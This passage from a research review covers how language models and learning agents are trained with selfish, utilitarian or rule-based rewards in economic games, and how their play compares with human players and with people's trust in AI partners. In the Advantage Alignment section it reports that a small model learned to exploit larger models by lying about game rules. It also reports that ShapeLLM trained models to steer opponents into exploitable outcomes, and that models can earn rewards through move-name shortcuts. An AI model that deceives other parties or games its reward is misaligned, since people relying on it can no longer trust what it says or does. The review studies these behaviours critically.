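These formulas prescribe different behaviour. Cooperating raises the total payoff by 2 whatever the opponent does (from 4 to 6, or from 2 to 4), so a utilitarian model should always cooperate. With the mixed reward, defecting against someone who has just cooperated earns 2 less than cooperating (1 instead of 3, or −2 instead of 0). Defecting against someone who has just defected carries no penalty and earns 1 more than cooperating. The best single move is therefore to copy the opponent's last move, as in tit-for-tat. The rule-based reward is 0 for either move against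 someone who has just defected, so it favours neither.

Each training run had 1,000 episodes. In each episode, the model played five rounds against a fixed tit-for-tat opponent or three rounds against another language model that was learning at the same time. The algorithm then updated the model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. Tennant and colleagues report averages over five runs.

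With the selfish reward, the model learned to defect nearly every time against tit-for-tat. This was short-sighted, because constant cooperation earns 3 per round, while constant defection earns 4 once and 1 per round after that. The model probably missed the better strategy because each reward covered only the current round.

The moral rewards also worked roughly as intended. The rule-based model almost never defected against a cooperator, and during training it came to prefer cooperation in general, although its reward did not require this. The utilitarian model learned to cooperate. The mixed model followed the same rule as the rule-based model while cooperating and defecting about equally often. When two language models trained against each other, the results were similar, except that the utilitarian and mixed models defected slightly more.

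Tennant and colleagues also tested whether moral rewards can undo selfish training. They rewarded models for their own payoffs for 500 episodes, then switched to the rule-based or utilitarian reward for another 500. By the end, these models had become more cooperative, but less so than models trained only on a moral reward. In later tests, the two groups played similarly.

### Transfer to other games

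A model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma may have learned either to raise the total payoff or just to cooperate. To find out which, Tennant and colleagues tested the models on four new games, with new names for the moves ("action3" and "action4") and an opponent that moved at random. The table shows the total payoff to both players, which the utilitarian reward measures. The last two columns give the average total against an opponent that cooperates half the time.

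| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Average if the model cooperates | Average if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time in all five games. In Defective Coordination, this gave an average total payoff of 1 when 4 was possible, which suggests that the model had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total. Only this game can distinguish the two, because cooperating is at least as good as defecting in the other four. Tennant and colleagues similarly suggest that training on the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation always raises the total, biased the model towards cooperating.

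The rule-based model did better. It almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the games, and it mostly defected after a defection, so it was responding to the opponent's last move. But its rule doesn't depend on the payoffs, so it is easier to apply to a new game.

The models' choices depended heavily on the names of the moves. When Tennant and colleagues kept the original names but swapped their meanings, the models still chose the names they had learned. The selfish model then looked very moral, because "action2" now meant cooperate, and the morally trained models looked worse. The order of the moves in the payoff table also mattered. When the researchers reversed both the rows and the columns, the selfish models cooperated as often as they had previously defected.

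Training also affected answers to prompts that contained no payoffs. When a prompt mentioned only a game and the opponent's last move, selfishly trained models still defected against cooperators more often than chance. When the choice was between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to clean alone, the models' answers were closer to random but still leaned toward the behavior they were trained on.

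Tennant and colleagues measured success by how well the models satisfied the reward formulas. In the main text of their paper, they do not compare the models with human players or ask whether people want a model to play this way. In a later position paper, *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) acknowledge that fixed moral rewards are simple, inflexible and unable to adapt to users with different preferences. They propose combining these rewards with reward models that learn from people's judgements.

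### How GPT-4o and people played before any training

Lu and colleagues first gave GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) the 18 games that van Leeuwen and Alger's participants had played, collected 50 independent answers to each, and compared the answers with a human benchmark, the choices of 112 people. They also tested o3-mini and o4-mini, two early-2025 models that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering.

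| Choice | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate when moving first | 30% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Trust game: invest | 44% | 97% | 0% | 1% |
| Trust game: share as trustee | 33% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Ultimatum game: propose an equal split | 51% | 96% | 2% | 1% |
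| Ultimatum game: accept an unequal offer | 91% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o cooperated far more than people did, and the two reasoning models were almost completely selfish. GPT-4o matched people closely only in how often it accepted unequal offers, and that match is partly due to averaging across offers. For example, when the proposer kept 85 points and offered 15, people accepted 81% of the time and GPT-4o 54%.

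GPT-4o's choices also depended little on the payoffs. In the trust game, the share of people who invested ranged from 18% to 62% depending on the payoffs, while GPT-4o's rate stayed between 94% and 100%. When moving first in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time but estimated that 53% of others would. People's average guess was 33%, close to the 30% who actually cooperated.

Some of the gap between the models may come from how they answered. GPT-4o's replies were limited to 20 characters, too few to write out a calculation, whereas reasoning models can work through the payoffs before answering.

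The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. Lu and colleagues had rewritten the human participants' instructions for a language model. GPT-4o cooperated after a defection only 2% of the time with the rewritten version, compared with 95% with the original. Raising the stated value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 made little difference.

Lu and colleagues then fitted van Leeuwen and Alger's formula, which combines inequity aversion with homo moralis, to GPT-4o's choices. They estimated α at 0.04, β at 0.61 and κ at 0.05, compared with 0.16, 0.24 and 0.10 for people. The high β reflects how often GPT-4o cooperated and shared. Lu and colleagues caution that these weights only summarise the choices and do not show how the model makes them.

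### Turning a utility function into training examples

Lu and colleagues did not try to make GPT-4o more like people. They trained one version of it to be selfish and another to follow homo moralis with κ = 0.5. All the examples came from a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. They made each example in four steps:

1. Draw four payoffs between 0 and 100 that make the game a prisoner's dilemma.
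2. Assume that 33% of opponents cooperate when moving first, 28% cooperate after cooperation and 11% cooperate after defection. These were the average guesses of van Leeuwen and Alger's participants, and they stayed the same in every example.
3. Calculate which strategy has the highest utility, given that the player is equally likely to move first or second.
4. Write a prompt that describes the game and an answer that shows the calculation and the final choice.

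Suppose that two players get 81 each if both cooperate and 38 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. Suppose also that the second player cooperates 28% of the time after the first cooperates and 11% of the time after the first defects. The first player then gets an average of 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 by cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 by defecting. A selfish player would therefore cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second.

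Averaged over both roles, that strategy earns 51.2 against the assumed opponents. If both players used it, one would get 90 and the other 34, for an average of 62. Homo moralis weights these two averages equally, giving a score of 56.6. A player who also answers cooperation with cooperation earns slightly less against the assumed opponents, 49.7, but would get 81 if both players used that strategy. This raises the score to 65.3, so Homo moralis cooperates when moving first and after cooperation, and defects after defection.

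Lu and colleagues made 400 examples for each version. They selected 80% of these so that the target strategy differed from what an altruistic or inequity-averse player would do, to keep the model from learning one of those preferences by mistake. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o to reproduce the answers.

### What the trained models chose

Lu and colleagues tested both versions on the original 18 games. As a simpler alternative to fine-tuning, they also gave the standard GPT-4o a few sentences telling it either to be purely self-interested or to care also about what would happen if the other participant acted the same way.

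| Choice | Told to be selfish | Trained to be selfish | Told to be moral | Trained to be moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate when moving first | 66% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 100% | 0% | 99% | 89% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after defection | 34% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust game: invest | 92% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: share as trustee | 97% | 55% | 99% | 88% |
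| Ultimatum game: propose an equal split | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accept an unequal offer | 95% | 56% | 52% | 49% |

Training worked better than prompting for the selfish version. A selfish player who moves second in the prisoner's dilemma should always defect. The trained model did so every time, while the prompted model always cooperated if the first player had.

For the moral version, prompting and training produced similar averages, but the results differed in a game where mutual cooperation pays 45 each and a lone defector gets 90 while the cooperator gets 10. Mutual cooperation gives a total of 90, less than the 100 from one player defecting, so homo moralis has no reason to answer cooperation with cooperation. The trained model cooperated in response to cooperation in 32% of its answers, compared with 98% for the prompted model. The comparison is somewhat unfair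 to prompting, since the prompts contained neither the formula nor a worked example. Lu and colleagues reply that detailed instructions would dictate the decision rule instead of giving the model a preference.

The selfish model often did not play selfishly outside the prisoner's dilemma. It shared money as a trustee 55% of the time, and it rejected every ultimatum offer of 15 points even though rejecting left it with 10. The untrained o3-mini and o4-mini were much closer to selfish play in both games. The selfish model's behaviour also depended on details of the set-up, and it shared only 9% of the time without cues about the agent's identity.

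The moral model had a similar problem. Lu and colleagues say that a homo moralis responder accepts any ultimatum offer, but the trained model rejected about half of the offers.

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish model always cooperated when moving first, although its own predictions favored defecting. In the game just described, it estimated that about half of opponents would cooperate whatever it did, so its expected score was about 28 points for cooperating and about 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that their choice of training examples caused this. To distinguish the selfish player from other types, they had included many games in which cooperating first was the selfish choice, and the model may have learned to cooperate first in every game.

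The estimated weights also missed some of their targets:

| | α (being behind) | β (being ahead) | κ (homo moralis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish version: target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish version: estimate | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Moral version: target | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Moral version: estimate | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The selfish version's β is almost the same as people's, but its choices are very different, so similar preference weights are poor evidence of similar behaviour. When moving first, it cooperated 100% of the time, compared with 30% for people. After the other player cooperated, it never cooperated in return, compared with 31% for people.

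### Driverless cars, prices and safety tests

Lu and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning had effects outside economic games, using dilemmas from a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues in which a driverless car must kill either its passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. GPT-4o without fine-tuning and both fine-tuned versions always judged it more moral to sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians, and 74% to 79% of people agreed. Since the model gave this answer without fine-tuning, fine-tuning cannot explain it.

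The versions differed when the question was which car they would buy. The table shows average willingness to buy, from 0 to 100, when the buyer imagines riding with a family member or a coworker:

| | Car that saves the most lives: family / coworker | Car that protects its passengers: family / coworker |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27 / 37 | 46 / 41 |
| GPT-4o | 66 / 71 | 14 / 21 |
| Trained to be selfish | 20 / 88 | 0 / 1 |
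| Trained to be moral | 66 / 67 | 7 / 2 |

People approved of cars that save the most lives but preferred to buy ones that protect their passengers, a reversal none of the models showed. Lu and colleagues interpret the selfish model's drop from 88 to 20 as self-interest responding to higher personal stakes. But the buyer is a passenger in both cases, and a selfish buyer would want the protective car, which the selfish model rated at or near zero.

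The pricing experiment has a clearer theoretical benchmark. Two sellers set prices for similar products over 300 rounds, with a cost of 1 per unit. If each maximises its own profit in a single round, both charge 1.47. If they act as one monopolist, both charge 1.93. One prompt warned against anything that would undermine profit, and the other encouraged experiments and pointed out that lower prices usually sell more. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs:

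| Sellers | Prompt that stressed protecting profit | Prompt that encouraged undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o agents | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two selfish versions | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two moral versions | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Customers paid least when both sellers were moral versions, which Lu and colleagues consider consistent with Kantian preferences. But the utility function implies higher prices. A Homo moralis seller considers the profit it would make if the other seller charged the same price, and that profit is highest at the monopoly price. With κ = 0.5 and the demand curve from the experiment, two such sellers would each charge about 1.71 in a single round, well above the selfish price of 1.47. The model may have learned a looser idea of moral behaviour from the wording of its training examples, which described a concern for "the right thing to do".

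The safety results are even harder to explain. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, the fine-tuned model scored 0.84 and the original GPT-4o scored 0.22. The fine-tuned model also gave fewer stereotyped answers and refused fewer harmless requests, while its accuracy on factual questions hardly changed. Lu and colleagues do not say whether they tested the selfish or the moral version. It is not obvious why training on 400 prisoner's dilemmas would help a model resist jailbreaks. A control model fine-tuned on 400 unrelated examples would show whether the content of the examples mattered.

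### What each method needs

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each move, not a known best strategy, so it could in principle work in games that are too complicated to solve. But the designer has to be able to calculate the score. A utilitarian reward requires knowing the other player's payoff, while the rule-based reward requires only remembering the other player's last move. The model may also learn a shortcut that earns the same reward, such as always choosing the word "action1".

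Training a model on computed choices needs no trial and error, and each example can show the reasoning behind a choice. But the designer must first solve every game and decide what the player should believe about others. The model can also learn bias from how the examples were selected, as may have happened with the selfish version's first moves.

Both methods worked best in the game that supplied the training data and became unreliable elsewhere. A designer would need to test a model in the situations where it will be used, even if its formula is good. Neither method trains on people's recorded choices, a separate approach with its own difficulties.

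### Training language models together

When Tennant and colleagues trained two models against each other, they gave both moral rewards. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn only from their own payoffs. They trained several open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, by having each play against itself in three two-player social dilemmas. All became greedy, including those that started out fairly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma.

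In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange one message each, then propose how many coins to take. If their requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins proportionally. The players do best over time if they tell the truth about their hands and let the player with the winning hand take all ten coins, which earns each player 50 per round on average. If both always ask for all ten, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

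Models rewarded for their own payoffs told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins. When Piche and colleagues instead rewarded models for the sum of both payoffs, the models cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but greedy models could exploit them. Selfish learners had similarly exploited the utilitarian agents in Tennant and colleagues' earlier simulations.

Piche and colleagues wanted models that cooperate without being exploitable, and adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary training reinforces a move according to the agent's own advantage, or how much better the move turned out than expected. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the partner:

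own advantage + *b* × partner's advantage × (sum of the agent's own past advantages),

where *b* is a fixed weight and recent rounds count more in the sum. Suppose that leaving coins to the partner has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +4 for the partner. If things have recently gone well for the agent and the weighted sum of past advantages is 0.5, the total is −1 + 4 × 0.5 = 1, and training reinforces the generous move. If things have gone badly and the weighted sum is −0.5, the total is −3, and training discourages it. The agent learns to help partners who have treated it well.

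The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from 2024, over eight training runs:

| Pairing | Payoff to the model named first | Payoff to its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards with summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
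| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment gives up some of the gains from full cooperation in return for protection against greedy partners. Its models also took some advantage of partners that always cooperated. Their reciprocity comes from a training rule that improves an agent's own long-run results, so it doesn't require concern for the partner.

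More capable models can still be exploited. Piche and colleagues trained the same small Qwen model to maximize its own payoff against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025, which they set to a low level of reasoning and did not train. The small model learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and so it deserved the coins. In a single run, it learned to exploit GPT-5 nano in a similar way. When the fixed opponent had instead been trained with Advantage Alignment, the small model learned to cooperate. *ShapeLLM*, another 2025 project that Piche and colleagues cite, trained language models to steer their opponents into outcomes that the models could exploit, so training that accounts for the other player's learning can also serve purely selfish ends.

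The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. All three attempts with a different model, Olmo3 7B, failed and produced malformed answers, although Piche and colleagues had not adjusted the settings for that model. Training also requires access to both players' rewards, and they tested the method only on pairs of players.

### Training the reasoning as well as the choice

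In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) criticised earlier work by Tennant and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues for using only games and for training models on choices without the reasoning behind them. The second criticism does not fit Lu and colleagues' current method, because their training answers include the calculation. An and Du used written moral dilemmas instead of games. In one, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will, and the model must decide whether to kill him.

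An and Du started with 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, reasoned through each dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and chose an action each time. An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas for which the model did not choose the same action all three times. They used 119 for training and 50 for testing.

They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, for each theory. The reward was 3 points for a choice that matched the theory, −1 for a mismatch, and −3 for an unclear answer. Each word in the model's reasoning that appeared on a list of keywords for the theory added 0.3 points, up to a maximum of 2. A mismatch could therefore earn at most 1 point, less than a match with no keywords.

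The alignment score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964 on the test dilemmas. The score for deontology rose from 0.207 to 0.657 halfway through training and then fell. Training did not improve the score for virtue ethics, which had started highest, at 0.586.

An and Du calculated how often the model's choices matched each of the three theories, then converted these rates into shares that add up to 1. The conversion formula can greatly exaggerate the differences between the rates, so a score of 0.964 does not mean that the model made the utilitarian choice 96% of the time. In its plainest form, the formula cannot give any theory more than 0.58, so they must have used a setting that widens the differences. They also report the best score reached at any point in training, measured on the test dilemmas themselves, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new dilemmas.

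The keyword reward is also a weak test of reasoning, because a model can earn it by mentioning the right concepts whether or not they affect its choice. An and Du suggest that future rewards could be based on the meaning of the reasoning instead of keyword counts.

People selected these dilemmas because they disagreed about them, but the "correct" answers came from Claude Sonnet 4, not from people. A high score therefore shows agreement with one model's reading of a moral theory. An and Du did not ask people whether they would want a model to follow that theory in every case.

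## Trained agents and people in the same games

Most of the agents described so far have only played with other agents. Some researchers have had groups of people and groups of learning agents play the same game separately, then compared the groups to test whether the agents behave like people. Others have had people and agents play together to test how people treat an agent and whether they want to play with it again.

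### Clean Up, side by side

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) had 120 people play Clean Up (also spelled Cleanup), a river-cleaning game, and trained agents on a similar version. Most of the same researchers later reinterpreted the results in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*.

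The participants came from University College London's participant pool and played in 24 groups of five. Each group played seven two-minute episodes in which players were identifiable and seven in which they were anonymous, and half the groups started with the anonymous ones. In the identifiable episodes, each player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the anonymous episodes, all the other players had the same colour, and participants saw only their own bar. Participants earned £15 plus half a penny per point.

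The researchers trained a separate population of 120 agents for each condition. Each agent practised for 100 million steps (100,000 episodes). They then sorted the agents into groups of five and recorded their play. The human participants had six short tutorials, and their groups did not improve significantly over the episodes that followed.

### A reward for reputation

Each agent learned from the apples it ate plus an intrinsic reward for keeping up with the others' cleaning. If *c* is the agent's recent cleaning and *c̄* is the group's average, the intrinsic reward is

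−α × max(*c̄* − *c*, 0) − β × max(*c* − *c̄*, 0).

This penalty has the same form as the Fehr-Schmidt penalties, but it compares recent cleaning instead of earnings. Recent cleaning is a running count that shrinks by 3% per step. The researchers gave each agent an α between 2.4 and 3.0, which scales the penalty for cleaning less than average, and a β between 0.16 and 0.20, which scales the penalty for cleaning more. With α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, an agent whose count is 3 below the average loses 8.1 at that step, while one whose count is 3 above it loses 0.54. The researchers interpret α as a dislike of having a worse reputation than others and β as a dislike of being taken advantage of.

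The formula penalizes agents for cleaning more or less than the group average and doesn't reward cleaning itself, so nobody is penalized if nobody cleans. But agents that explore at random clean different amounts, and the penalty for being below the average is about 15 times the penalty for being above it, so training tends to make the whole group clean more. After training, the penalties were small compared with the reward from apples.

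In the anonymous condition, the researchers added a lot of noise to the agents' information about one another's cleaning. The agents calculated their intrinsic reward from this information, so the noise weakened the link between cleaning and reputation.

### The effect of anonymity

Both people and agents cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable. The table gives group averages from the 2025 version:

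| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Total points | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality score | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The totals for people and agents are not comparable because the human episodes had twice as many steps and different rates of apple growth and waste buildup. The changes between conditions are easier to compare. Identifiable agents earned 78% more than anonymous ones, while identifiable people earned 25% more.

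Anonymous human groups cleaned 85% as much as identifiable ones and earned 80% as many points, so the 2025 version's conclusion that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation in this game is too strong.

One reason may be that even a selfish player had some incentive to clean. The researchers counted a player as a cooperator in an episode if they cleaned for at least 76 steps. Lone cooperators ate 150 apples on average, compared with 110 per player when nobody cooperated. But when the other four players cooperated, a free rider ate more than a cooperator, averaging 465 apples compared with 372. These payoffs resemble Chicken more than the prisoner's dilemma. However, they are averages from observed play, so differences in skill may explain part of the pattern.

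### What the model predicted

The effect of anonymity on cleaning was largely built into the model. Cleaning is the behavior that counts in the formula, and the noise makes the comparison unreliable in the anonymous condition. McKee and colleagues described this result as expected.

But the formula doesn't specify when or where to clean. McKee and colleagues therefore treated the way agents divided the work as a prediction to test on people, although they published the model and the human results together. Agents could take turns cleaning the river, or each could clean its own stretch. When they were identifiable, they took turns more and kept to separate stretches less, and so did people.

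People's turn-taking only loosely matched that of identifiable agents. The turn-taking score is 0 if the same player makes every trip to the river and 1 if the players rotate perfectly. Five players would score about 0.59 if each were equally likely to go next. Identifiable agents scored well above this, but people scored only 0.62. The score expected by chance is lower in groups where some players clean more often than others, so people may have rotated somewhat more than the comparison with 0.59 implies, but they did not follow anything close to a strict rota.

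Groups that took turns more also earned more. In a statistical analysis, turn-taking accounted for 47% of the effect of identifiability on the agents' earnings and 29% of the effect on people's. The researchers did not make any groups take turns, so this does not show that taking turns caused the higher earnings.

### Why similar behaviour may have different causes

The 2025 version suggests that both people and agents took turns because turn-taking is easy to learn in this game. When a cleaner leaves the river, apples soon become scarce unless someone else goes, which gives the others a clear signal to clean. Territories are harder to discover because an agent that moves at random rarely stays in one small area, and people who play video games are used to exploring the whole map. If this is right, the layout of the game produced the similarity between people and agents, and players with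 quite different motives could have ended up taking turns.

People reported caring more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.8), so concern for reputation was probably part of their motivation. But the colours and bars also helped players see whose turn it was, respond to what others had done and fine the right person, and the experiment changed all of these at once.

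The agents' motivation is also simpler than a person's concern for reputation. Their penalty depends only on cleaning counts and applies even if no other agent treats them differently for how much they clean. The 2025 version acknowledges that other models might reproduce the results and that reputation may not be why people cooperate. It argues that inequity-averse agents would not react to anonymity, because their rewards do not depend on other agents' identities, but it does not report a test of this.

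### Playing Coins with an agent

No one in the Clean Up experiment played with an agent, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have liked the agents as partners. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) studied this in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, using a two-player game called Coins. The players move around a small room collecting coins in their own colour or the other player's. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but collecting one in the other player's colour also takes 2 points from that player. Their combined score is highest if each collects only their own colour.

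The researchers trained a selfish agent with a Social Value Orientation of 0° and a prosocial one with 45°. Each agent practised only against copies of itself. The selfish agent took every coin it could, and the prosocial one learned to leave the other player's coins alone. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each by replacing about half of its chosen moves. They then ran three studies with 501 people in total:

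- In the first study, 101 people played 12 one-minute rounds, three with each of the four agents. After every round they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent was. After every two rounds they said which of the two agents they preferred.
- The second study repeated this with 99 people but added 2 points to every payoff, so that nobody could lose points.
- In the third study, 301 people each played one round with one agent and rated it. They then chose whether to play a final round with the same agent or alone.

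People rated the prosocial agents much warmer than the selfish ones, and the steady agents more competent than the clumsy ones. They preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones. Between the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one.

### Score or impression?

People tended to prefer agents with which they had scored more points, but their impressions of the agents predicted their preferences better than the scores did. In the first study, a model based on ratings of warmth and competence explained about 44% of the variation in stated preferences, compared with 36% for a model based on scores. In the third study, which measured real choices, the figures were 24% and 10%. A one-unit increase in rated warmth roughly doubled the odds that someone would play with the agent again. Warmth remained a predictor when the researchers controlled for scores.

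In the first two studies, people liked an agent slightly less if they thought it was more competent, and in the third, competence had no clear effect on their choice. McKee and colleagues had not expected this. A likely reason is that a skilled selfish agent takes more of the other player's coins than an unskilled one. People might value competence more in a game where the agent's skill benefits them.

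The ratings do not show that people chose an agent because they saw it as warm. The researchers varied how the agents played, which affected both the points people earned and how they felt about the round, so someone who enjoyed the round might have rated the agent as warm for that reason. People also chose between an agent and playing alone, so the study does not show whether they would prefer a prosocial agent to another person.

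In written comments, some participants said they felt guilty about taking coins from the prosocial agents, while others were angry at the selfish ones. McKee and colleagues note that this guilt conflicts with earlier research that found people "keen to exploit benevolent AI".

### The machine penalty

People usually cooperate less with machines than with other people, a gap that researchers call the machine penalty. For example, drivers are more likely to refuse the right of way to a self-driving car than to a human driver. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that an AI system was making decisions for their partner. When they were unsure whether an AI was involved, they behaved normally. Hiding the machine's involvement can therefore reduce the penalty,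 but it deceives people.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, tested whether an openly artificial partner could avoid the machine penalty. In their experiment, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Players earned 70 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator 10. Both partners sent two messages before each choice.

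The artificial partners were all GPT-4, in a version from June 2023. Wang and colleagues did not fine-tune it. They gave it one of three personalities through its instructions:

- The cooperative agent tried to raise both players' payoffs and cared about its partner's feelings.
- The selfish agent cared only about its own payoff.
- The fair agent cared about fairness and about both players, but put its own interests first.

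Each of the eight conditions had 144 participants. In four conditions, participants were told whether their partners were humans or machines, and in the rest they were told only that their partners might be either. The table shows the results for participants who knew what their partners were. "Broken agreements" are cases in which a player defected after both players had agreed to cooperate. Trust ratings run from −3 to 3.

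| Partner | People's cooperation, compared with a human partner | Agreements broken by people | Agreements broken by the partner | How trustworthy people rated the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | – | 45% | 45% | −0.6 |
| Fair agent | 4 points lower | 57% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Cooperative agent | 17 points lower | 68% | 0% | 2.4 |
| Selfish agent | 27 points lower | 79% | 72% | −1.4 |

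The difference in people's cooperation with fair agents and with human partners was not statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues concluded that fair agents had overcome the penalty. But the confidence interval runs from 5 points more cooperation with fair agents to 13 points less, so the result does not establish that people treated the two equally.

The human and machine partners also behaved differently. Fair agents kept nine in ten agreements, while people kept just over half. People therefore cooperated about as much with a machine as with a person only when the machine was much more reliable. Even then, they broke more agreements with the machine, so some penalty against machines remained.

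### Why fair agents might do better

Wang and colleagues attribute this to strong reciprocity, which means being willing to cooperate but ready to stop if the other side does not. They argue that people recognise this pattern from each other and apply the same norms to fair agents. After the game, participants guessed how often others in their condition had cooperated, with a bonus for accuracy. Guesses were highest in the fair-agent condition, and participants who guessed higher also cooperated more. With the cooperative agents, opinions were split between returning the agents' cooperation and exploiting it.

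Game theory experts also read the reasoning that GPT-4 wrote before it broke an agreement. They judged that the fair agents defected mainly to avoid risk or unequal outcomes. The selfish agents had promised to cooperate almost every time, but they usually reasoned that defecting was better whatever the partner did.

Across the three types of agent, people cooperated most with those that occasionally broke an agreement. The curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to these data peaks when an agent breaks just under a fifth of its agreements. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not vary the rate of broken agreements on its own. The agents also differed in other ways, including what they wrote in their messages.

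The comparison between fair and cooperative agents has a more serious problem. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, the later version of the paper, shows that participants who knew their partners were machines met the fair agents in Xi'an and the cooperative ones in Kunming. Differences between the students could therefore explain some of the 13-point gap between the two conditions. Among participants who were not told what their partners were, the gap was only 4 points and not significant, though they too met the two types of agent in different cities.

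It is also unclear whether the result applies to other models. Wang and colleagues ran simulations with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024, and found broadly similar behaviour. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more promises than GPT-4 when given the same fair personality, and none of the three simulated models played with people.

Changing the rules of the game may also reduce the penalty. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) ran a public goods game with nearly 2,000 people. Letting players either reward or punish each other increased cooperation with partners they assumed were machines, but the penalty disappeared only when players could do both.

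### Humanlike partners and good partners

An agent that copied Wang and colleagues' participants would have broken 45% of its agreements. According to their fitted curve, people would have cooperated with it slightly less than with an agent that never broke any. The fair agent did well partly because it was more reliable than a person, so its success is poor evidence that machines should be more humanlike in general.

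People also don't necessarily treat an agent better because they value it more. In Wang and colleagues' study, participants rated the cooperative agent as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than the fair agent, yet they broke more agreements with it. The cooperative agent was also the better partner for them, because it almost always cooperated and left them with 70 or 80 points, while someone who trusted the fair agent sometimes ended up with 10. If participants had been able to choose a partner, as they were in McKee, Bai and Fiske's study, many might have picked the cooperative agent, the one they were most willing to exploit.

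Wang and colleagues advise manufacturers not to design machines that focus only on helping people. This advice may suit the owner of an agent that negotiates with strangers, who will lose money if it always gives way. But the people it negotiates with would probably prefer an agent that always keeps its word.

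## Language models compared with human results in economic experiments

Wang and colleagues made GPT-4 fair by instructing it to be fair. A model with no such instruction, and no training on a fairness objective, still gives an amount when asked to divide $10. That amount depends on the model's training text and on the later training that companies use to make models helpful and polite. Researchers have measured these default tendencies with the games that economists use to study people.

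### How the comparison works

Researchers turn the instructions for human participants into a prompt and ask the model for its choice many times, usually in a new conversation each time so that earlier answers cannot affect later ones. They then compare the average and spread of the model's choices with a human benchmark. Some also estimate the weights in a utility function, such as α and β, as van Leeuwen and Alger did for people.

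Economic experiments never translate exactly to language models, because a model has no use for the money that a human participant takes home. Researchers can tell the model that it owns the money, that it is playing someone who does, or that it is advising a person. Human participants have only one of these roles, and for some models the choice of role affects the results more than anything else in the prompt.

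### Dictator games

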